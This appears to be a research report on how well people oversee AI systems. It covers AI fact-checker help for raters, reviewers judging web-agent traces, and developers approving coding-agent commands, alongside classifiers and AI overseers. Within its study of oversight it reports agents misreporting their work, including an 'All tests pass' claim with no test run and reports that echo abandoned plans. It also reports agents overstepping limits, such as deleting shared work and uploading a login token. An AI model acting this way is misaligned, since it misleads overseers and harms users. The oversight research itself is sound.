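Splitting a hard judgment into small parts may make it easier to check, but people may still need help with each part. An AI can give them its conclusion, its reasons or its sources, or only highlight the doubtful words. AISI asks whether people tend to ignore such help or follow it uncritically. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this at Google DeepMind with people who checked single sentences from a chatbot's answers.

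### The sentences, the raters and the AI checker

The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the team treated their majority verdict as correct. The raters in the experiments were online workers with no particular skill in fact-checking, and they could search the web. In the first experiment, they had no AI help and rated about 25 sentences an hour.

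The AI checker, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. For example, to check the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one page on how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 g).

The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that agreed with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 remaining runs, the confidence was 0.61. The confidence scores were fairly well calibrated, so the checker was right more often when its confidence was higher.

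### Sending uncertain claims to people

Jain and colleagues accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise used the majority verdict of the human raters. This rule sent 280 sentences, about 15%, to people.

| Who decides | Right on all sentences | Right on the 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% | – |
| Majority of raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI checker | 87.7% | 60.5% |
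| AI checker, with raters deciding the uncertain ones | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The raters were worse than the AI overall but still improved the result, because they only had to be better on the sentences they received:

gain = share sent to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on that share)

The gain here is 0.146 × (71.3 − 60.5), or 1.6 percentage points. The true gain may be slightly smaller, because the team chose the threshold using the same sentences it used to measure the gain.

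The rule does not catch errors the AI makes confidently. From the reported accuracies, we calculate that the checker got about 236 sentences wrong, about 125 of them above the threshold, so no rater would see those. Even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Routing questions by the AI's confidence has done worse in newer studies with other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions ranging from graduate-level science to spotting deception, and found a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the questions where it was least confident, people without help were right 28.4% of the time and the AI 37.7%, so sending those questions to people would have lowered accuracy.

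Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents. Majorities of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all items, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 78.0%. But across 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of human help, even the best rule for choosing between people and the AI based on confidence scores, picked after the results were in, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

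### Quotations or a verdict

The DeepMind team next tested whether AI help could make raters better at checking the uncertain sentences. It compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of about 72 raters for each. Some groups saw only search results, with or without the quotations the checker had selected. Others also saw its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. One group saw a "debate" between two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. All the groups given help saw a warning that the help might be misleading.

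In her 2024 talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers explains that people may be more accurate on average with an assistant, but less accurate than they would be alone when the assistant is wrong. The table therefore separates the sentences the checker judged correctly from those it judged incorrectly.

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | d' | c |
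|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | 0.60 |

We calculated the 45% from the other figures in its row, and d' and c from the split. A catch means answering correctly when the checker was wrong, and a false alarm means contradicting the checker when it was right. The first two groups never saw the checker's verdict, so their figures measure how well their own answers would have exposed its errors.

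The quotations mainly raised sensitivity (d'). The reasoning and verdict mainly raised the criterion (c), so raters contradicted the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. Adding the AI's confidence gave similar results. Raters were right 84% of the time when the AI was right and roughly 46% of the time when it was wrong.

A quotation gives raters more evidence to consider alongside what they already know, but they may rely on a verdict instead of their own evidence. Suppose the checker quotes the correct figure of 58.8 mg for strawberries but misreads it as 5.88 and calls the sentence inaccurate. A rater who follows the verdict makes the same mistake, but one who reads the quotation can get the right answer. Jain and colleagues also suggest that the checker's sources may still be useful when its conclusion is wrong.

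They describe the drop from 61.5% to about 45% as over-reliance. But following an adviser that is right more than half the time always lowers accuracy somewhat on the cases it gets wrong, as it did with the radiologists. The AI was right on 60.5% of these sentences, so the criterion that minimises total errors for the group that saw the verdict is about 0.45. Moving to that from their criterion of 0.60 would raise accuracy by only about 0.2 points. The larger problem is that the verdict and reasoning did so little to help raters tell when the AI was right and when it was wrong. If the raters are there mainly to catch the AI's errors, though, misses matter more than false alarms and a criterion of 0.60 is much too high.

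There is strong evidence that verdicts make raters less accurate when the AI is wrong (p < 0.001 for the group in the table), but weaker evidence that quotations are the best form of help. Quotations were the only form that significantly beat no help (p = 0.023), but with nine comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one such result nearly a fifth of the time. Their overall lead over quotations with reasoning and a verdict was not significant.

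*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning from an AI increased over-reliance, while highlighting in the text did not. Still, people who saw a wrong AI suggestion in any form did worse than people who saw no suggestion. An AI verdict may also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned more for being accurate. Raters would then report fewer doubtful items to a manager who sends such items to a second reviewer.

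Giving raters more material did not always help. Raters who saw only the search results were right 68.7% of the time, barely more often than those without help, so the checker's selection of relevant quotations seems to matter. Accuracy was lowest with debate, at 64.9%, perhaps because it had twice as much text as any other form of help and raters stopped reading.

All nine forms of help made raters slower, and search results alone slowed them most. Even when the team offered to double raters' hourly pay if they were at least 80% accurate, raters who saw the AI's verdict did much worse on claims the AI got wrong than raters without help.

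### Practised raters and lists of answers

The team then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. Their majority verdicts were right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences. This raised the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when raters had no help. However, people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so some of this gain may have come from practice.

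A later round supports that explanation. Individual raters without help had by then improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The system was right 90.3% of the time when raters had no help and 90.5% when they saw quotations. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered their individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Help that is useful or harmless for beginners can therefore make experienced raters less accurate, so a company would need to retest its interface as its reviewers improve.

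The newer studies give little support for showing several possible answers as a compromise between a verdict and bare evidence. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two likeliest answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, which was about as accurate as the AI alone. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong.

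Shi and colleagues showed raters a list of three AI-written answers in random order and hid the AI's confidence, so that raters couldn't tell which answer it was most confident in. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy was 20.6% with the list and 36.7% without it. In one set of deception tests, when the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time. On a set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 percentage points lower with the list. The AI that wrote the list could not search the web, so raters got plausible answers without the sources that had helped raters at DeepMind. These comparisons are observational, and other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

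### Links and coloured marks

Sources can also make people trust an answer without checking it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed AI search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust in the answers, and invented or broken links raised it as much as valid ones. A link is easy to notice, but its presence is weak evidence that the answer is right. The DeepMind checker reduced this risk by using software to confirm that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results, though a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant or come from an unreliable page.

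Coloured marks can direct people to the parts most worth checking, if the marks are in the right places. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three AI-written programs with errors and ten minutes to fix each. One program had no marks, one had marks on words the model had generated with low probability, and one had marks on code that a programmer would probably edit. The two kinds of mark covered almost the same amount of text across the three programs.

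| Marks | Minutes per program | Tests passed | Marked code that people changed | Unmarked code that people changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 | 38% | – | 21% |
| Improbable words | 9.6 | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| Likely edits | 8.6 | 50% | 65% | 13% |

People worked faster with marks on likely edits than with marks on improbable words (p < 0.01). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Marking improbable words gave no measurable benefit over leaving the code unmarked.

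A word can be improbable without being wrong. For example, a model naming a new variable can choose among many good names, so each has a low probability. One of the programs converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra "0" to every answer. The marks for likely edits picked out exactly that "0", while the marks for improbable words fell on correct code such as "if" and "return". This is the same problem as brightening the poor gauges on a control panel. A mark draws attention to a passage, which helps only if marked passages are more likely to be wrong.

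But Vasconcelos and colleagues made the marks for likely edits by having other programmers fix the same three programs and marking whatever at least four out of six had changed. A real coding tool would have to predict the edits from work on other programs, so its marks would be less accurate. Even good marks can miss errors. Deleting the "0" made the base 7 program pass every test, but it would still have failed in one rare case the tests did not cover.

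Probabilities worked better in an experiment on AI search. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 120 people to compare pairs of cars by the ratio of cargo space to length. Some saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and others also saw the more probable numbers in green. On the third pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong figure, which the colouring marked red. On that pair, 26% of people without colours chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw only red marks and 58% of those who saw both colours.

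In this study, the marks were valid largely because of how the researchers designed the task. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the third pair, so low probability and error usually occurred together. Checking was also easy, because a second query would return the right figure.

People with the marks made more queries and took somewhat longer. Among people who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with marks asked a useful follow-up when the answer was wrong, and 5 of 24 did when it was right. Without marks, 2 of 19 did so in each case. If we treat a follow-up as a flag, d' was about 0.8 with marks and 0 without them. The groups are small, but the marks seem to have helped people decide when to check, rather than only making them check more often.

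Colours can also lower trust in general. In Li and Aral's experiment, marking uncertain passages reduced trust in the answers even when other marks showed high confidence. Li and Aral measured trust rather than accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether people became better at spotting errors.

### Answering before seeing the advice

A designer can also choose when people see the AI's answer. Cognitive forcing interrupts people's automatic acceptance of that answer, for example by making them commit to their own judgment first. In the logic puzzles about sick aliens, this reduced over-reliance but added about 17 seconds per puzzle and hardly changed people's scores.

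Cognitive forcing doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which forcing worked more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. But it cites an experiment with 373 people on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

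Committing to an answer first preserves the evidence a person already has but adds no new evidence, so it should help least where people's own judgment is weak. Sources can add evidence if people can check them easily. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone.

An interface could ask raters for a first answer and then show them quotations instead of a verdict, though none of these experiments tested that combination. The delay would matter less if raters saw only the uncertain items. With DeepMind's threshold, spending an extra 17 seconds on each sentence that goes to a rater would add an average of 2.5 seconds per sentence across all sentences.

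## Users checking what a web-browsing agent did

When someone sends an AI agent to compare prices on the web, the answer depends on dozens of actions, any of which could have gone wrong. Many users want to do something else while the agent works, so they have to decide whether to trust the result after it finishes. To help them, agents usually provide a trace, which is a record of the plan, each action and the reason for it, often with screenshots of the web pages.

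The clues to an error can be far apart in an agent's trace. Suppose a family asks how much it would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and the agent can't find the price of a child's ticket, so it estimates one. One line of the trace may mention the estimate, and a screenshot may show that the price is missing, but the final answer gives only a total. A reviewer has to find these clues among many steps that went well, and reading the whole trace could take longer than looking up the prices.

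*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check traces of an agent's actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. The participants used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent can browse the web, run code and handle files.

### Small errors in everyday tasks

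In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

| Task | Attempts that ended with a wrong result |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
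| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that three items had been added and believed it, but the cart held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the website's appetizer section, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. Only one recipe list was fully correct, but the researchers counted four others as acceptable. One of these had five of the six recipes, and the participant called it "probably good enough".

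In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent estimated the child's price because it couldn't find the actual one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay different prices. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

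Participants could notice an error and fail to correct it, or decide that it didn't matter, so these figures don't measure how often they noticed errors. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and chose to trust it anyway.

### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers chose finished tasks with known answers, so that they could measure how well people judged them. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. The team prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

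- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a written answer with citations, where clicking on a phrase opened the relevant screenshot
- a checklist of requirements that the answer had to meet, followed by the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests.

Participants judged two wrong answers and one right one with each kind, and they could always open the full trace. The times include thinking aloud and writing down reasons.

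| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Minutes per wrong answer | Minutes per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 | 9.6 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 | 8.2 |

The checklist did best, but the percentages on wrong answers represent only 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each kind of summary also came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. Scoring differed too, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a response to both wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two shown with each of the other summaries.

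The checklist may have helped partly by making people look harder. Participants turned to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. Some found the checklist hard to follow because it separated the facts from the order of events. But it gave them specific things to look for, and one participant praised it for showing what the agent couldn't find.

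### Why a sensible process is weak evidence

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often cited the agent's process as their reason. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable", and others called the steps logical. Some also believed the answer just because there was supporting evidence, without looking through all the screenshots.

An agent's process can help users spot errors. One participant correctly rejected a list of family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But a strange process is much stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than a sensible process is that it's right. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and it follows a sensible process for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing a strange process would lower the chance that an answer is right from 50% to 20%, while seeing a sensible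 one would raise it only to 54%. A user who rejected every answer with a strange process would catch a fifth of the errors.

An agent's run can look sensible even when it is wrong, because the mistake is often in how the agent carried out one step. A flowchart with the steps "open the aquarium's website", "find the prices" and "calculate the saving" looks the same whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a larger experiment with 248 people, also found that plausible plans led users to misplace their trust in agents doing everyday tasks such as booking flights.

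An agent's own report can make its process look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared the plans, actions and final reports of coding agents in thousands of real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to about 9% of the actions, though any summary has to leave most of them out. The bigger problem for a reviewer is that the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. The comparison used only broad types of action, such as reading or editing files, so it doesn't show that the reports were false. But a reviewer who relies on such a report may be judging the abandoned plan instead of the agent's actual process.

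People who do some checking may not check the right thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes wrote a program with a hidden flaw. The flawed program passed the supplied tests, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the flaw in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

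The study traced where the checking broke down:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two flaws without a targeted check. They missed more flaws when choosing what to check than at any other stage. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A list of requirements might help by reminding people to test refunds. It would help less in the five cases where people saw evidence of the flaw but misread it.

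### A redesigned display

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant passage and screenshot, with the important part highlighted, and could follow links to the original websites.

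Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could browse the web themselves and had a suggested limit of five minutes per answer. We calculated the counts in the first two rows from the paper's averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
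| Right answers wrongly rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Seconds taken when catching an error | 271 | 230 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

Accuracy hardly changed (Hedges' g = 0.18). Participants were faster when they correctly found an error (g = −0.65), and their confidence rose most when they accepted a wrong answer (g = 0.85).

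People caught the same number of errors with the new display as without it, and the small gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have found some of the mistakes by rechecking the approvals people felt unsure about. That difference disappeared with the new display.

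With only 12 participants, these results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the display's effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display could have improved accuracy considerably or reduced it somewhat. The interval for the time taken to find an error also includes zero (−1.54 to 0.12). The interval for confidence in wrong answers barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88), but its formula treats verdicts by the same person as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

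The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the higher confidence, but they would have to test the display without them to find out. They made the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that a requirement was met, the display showed a green tick. That tick adds no evidence to the agent's claim, so a reviewer who treats it as confirmation counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's reading of an X-ray.

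An independent checker could make the ticks more informative, but the display would then depend on the checker's quality. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that AI checkers agreed with people less about whether an agent's process was sound than about whether its result was. Software can also pick out the pages worth reading. *HANSEL* (2026), which presents such a tool for web agents, found that only a small fraction of the pages an agent visited contributed directly to its answer.

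Reviewing fewer pages would save time, but it might not reveal what the agent had left out. One question in the third study asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive jobs when they joined. The agent named only one of the three correct people, and checking that name would not reveal the other two. One participant said of the agent's searches, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

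Ordinary users might do worse than these participants, who worked in technology, knew that their task was to find errors and saw a wrong answer half the time. Several said they would not make the same effort in everyday life. Many used the browser to do the agent's task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays. Participants also spent only about four minutes on each answer, while reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) needed 8 to 12 minutes for each trace from industrial tasks.

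### How AI overseers respond to traces

Another AI could check the traces if people can't read them all. *Beyond Accuracy* tested how a longer account of an assistant's steps affects such an AI overseer. Five language models judged 19 restaurant recommendations, each in a sound version and in one that broke one of the user's requirements. The overseers could always see customer reviews, including one that revealed the flaw. They saw either no account of the assistant's steps, a short one, a detailed one covering every requirement, or a detailed one with an added claim that the assistant had rechecked a requirement. In the flawed recommendations, that was the requirement the restaurant failed to meet.

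The table covers the condition in which the reviews did not show which restaurant they were about.

| Account of the steps | Flawed recommendations caught | Sound ones wrongly rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claimed recheck | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer accounts mainly made the overseer more inclined to reject recommendations (a lower c), with little change in its ability to tell flawed ones from sound ones (d'). In about 60% of false alarms, where the overseer rejected a sound recommendation, it explained that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews removed this problem and greatly reduced false alarms. But even with labels, three of the five models rejected more sound recommendations as the account grew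 longer. The largest increase was in a Qwen model, whose false alarm rate rose from 25% to 65%. The rate hardly changed for two Claude models.

The experiment was a poor test of whether a trace can hide an error, because the flaw was always in plain view. Without any account, the overseers missed only about four of 285 flawed recommendations, which left almost no room for the catch rate to improve. The errors in the web agent's traces were much harder to find.

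Long explanations seem to have the opposite effect on people. In Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, groups of 25 people judged an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong. We calculated d' and c from the acceptance rates, counting a rejection as a flag.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
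|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Answer and the model's reasoning | 75% | 54% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures suggest that reasoning helped people tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as arguments on both sides did (d' of 0.57 and 0.54). The reasoning also made people less willing to reject an answer, which the arguments on both sides did not. Palod and colleagues conclude, however, that reasoning persuades people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

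A longer account raised the criterion in people and lowered it in AI overseers. This difference may come from the tasks. The AI overseers could see the evidence and had instructions to act as independent quality-control reviewers, while the people had little means of checking the answers. Neither study tested people and AI overseers on the same items.

AI overseers can also be too trusting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a small Claude model compare claims in coding agents' reports with the record of their actions. One agent had reported "All tests pass" although its log showed no test run. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67% as supported, while a person accepted 36% of the same claims. Judged against the person's answers, the model caught 26 of 63 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 7 of 36 supported ones, which gives a d' of about 0.64 and a c of 0.54.

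A confident ending can mislead AI judges, much as a sensible process misleads people. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), the best AI judge of customer-service agents had an area under the curve of only 0.65 when distinguishing false reports of success from true ones. Guessing would give 0.5. On another set of tasks, judges rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely reported success.

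The clearest advantage of AI overseers over people may be in checking every step. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated support desk. When a fault left the final reply unchanged, a model given only the request and the reply could not tell the faulty run from the sound one. When prompted to check each step, the same model caught every fault of this kind and flagged none of 100 sound runs. Real traces are messier than this simulation, and some errors take more judgment to detect. In *Beyond Final Answers*, an AI judge and human reviewers agreed fairly well on factual and procedural errors but only slightly on errors of logic.

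## Developers approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Reviewing their work afterward is too late if they have already deleted the wrong files, so they can ask for permission before they act. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, such as running a set of tests, but a few are not. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions incidents inside the company in which an agent misread an instruction and deleted shared work, uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database.

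In that March 2026 post, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. In August it reported 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in a thousand were dangerous. But many users had also stopped reviewing some or all commands. By August, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

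### One dangerous command per session

The August figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The post announced that an automated classifier would approve or block actions instead of the user, and reported a test of how well people had been doing that job. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The post calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), calls them developers. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

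Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it. Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%).

Testers caught 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier caught (15%) and approved the other 800. They caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%), so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Requiring both to approve would have raised the catch rate only from the classifier's 89.0% to 89.6%.

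Anthropic does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity (d') or criterion (c) from the test alone. As an illustration, we can borrow the 3% of requests that ordinary users refused:

d' = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 = 0.78

c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) = 1.49

This mixes users working on their own projects with testers. Users may refuse a harmless command because they want the job done differently, and testers have less reason to do that. Some of the commands users refused were probably dangerous. The table shows how much the borrowed figure matters.

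| Assumed refusal rate for harmless commands | d' | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.71 |
| 3% (users in August) | 0.78 | 1.49 |
| 7% (users in March) | 0.38 | 1.29 |

Under all three assumptions, the testers were very reluctant to refuse commands, but their sensitivity could have been anywhere from poor to moderate. They may also have been laxer than they would be at work, since a command that wipes a test environment harms nobody. But knowing they were being evaluated could have made them stricter.

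Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, which is worth more if it can work unattended. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Anthropic published the test in its announcement of the new default, without listing the planted commands or giving the classifier's false alarm rate. In March, it had reported that an earlier version blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions that it treated as harmless, taken from its own employees' sessions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide enough that the classifier was very probably better than these testers, but the size of its advantage in ordinary work is less certain.

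Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Willison, an independent developer, finds it believable that auto mode beats constant approval. But he notes that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the planted commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the post's separate claims about attacks hidden in web pages and files.

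### Rarity and fading attention

Testers may have missed the commands because danger was rare, because their attention faded, or because the prompts told them too little.

The rarity of bad commands could explain the high criterion, since people looking for rare abnormal cells also become reluctant to report them. People did much better than in the coding test when bad requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, which gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7. But they also answered only 18 prompts,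 each of which described the action in plain words, so the comparison with the coding test can't isolate the effect of rarity.

Testers in the coding test seemed to pay less attention as a session went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the command at random. If it didn't, the group that saw it late may have included more people who clicked through prompts quickly.

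A decline like this is one of the oldest findings in research on attention. In 1943, the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a clock-like pointer move in steps and had to report an occasional double step. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* says that tests with this clock lasted more than two hours and that even highly motivated people made mistakes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that performance fell reliably after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

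Researchers still dispute whether people become worse at telling signals from non-signals (lower sensitivity), demand more evidence before reporting a signal (a stricter criterion), or stop looking for a while. A 1995 analysis of 42 studies found lower sensitivity in most conditions. Critics reply that a stricter criterion can look like lower sensitivity, because false alarms in many of these tasks are already close to zero and can't fall much further.

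The coding test has the same ambiguity. If testers refused 3% of harmless commands throughout, their d' fell from about 0.9 to 0.2, but if that rate dropped from 3% to 0.5%, d' stayed at 0.9 and the whole decline came from a stricter criterion. A decline also doesn't have to come from tiredness. Klein and Feltmate describe an explanation in which people at first overestimate how often signals occur, then become stricter as they learn the true rate. If this is right, some of the fall over a session happens because signals are rare.

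Programmers also have to answer every prompt before work can continue, whereas Mackworth's observers could wait for a signal. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". They then surveyed others about permission requests. Of the 107 who answered these questions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These self-reports are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6% unless the testers behaved very differently from the survey respondents.

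Scrutiny may also decline over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who trusted the code more would still inspect it as thoroughly. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because better code also gives a careful reviewer less to comment on, and the study did not directly measure whether the code had improved.

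### Prompts that say too little

Some commands can't be judged from their text alone. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes old build files and recompiles a program. What it removes depends on a separate file in the project. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell these two cases apart (d' = 0), however alert they are.

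*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Of the 290 incident reports it analyzed, 31 involved an uninformative approval prompt and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking for approval. The two problems may be connected, since people have little reason to keep reading uninformative prompts.

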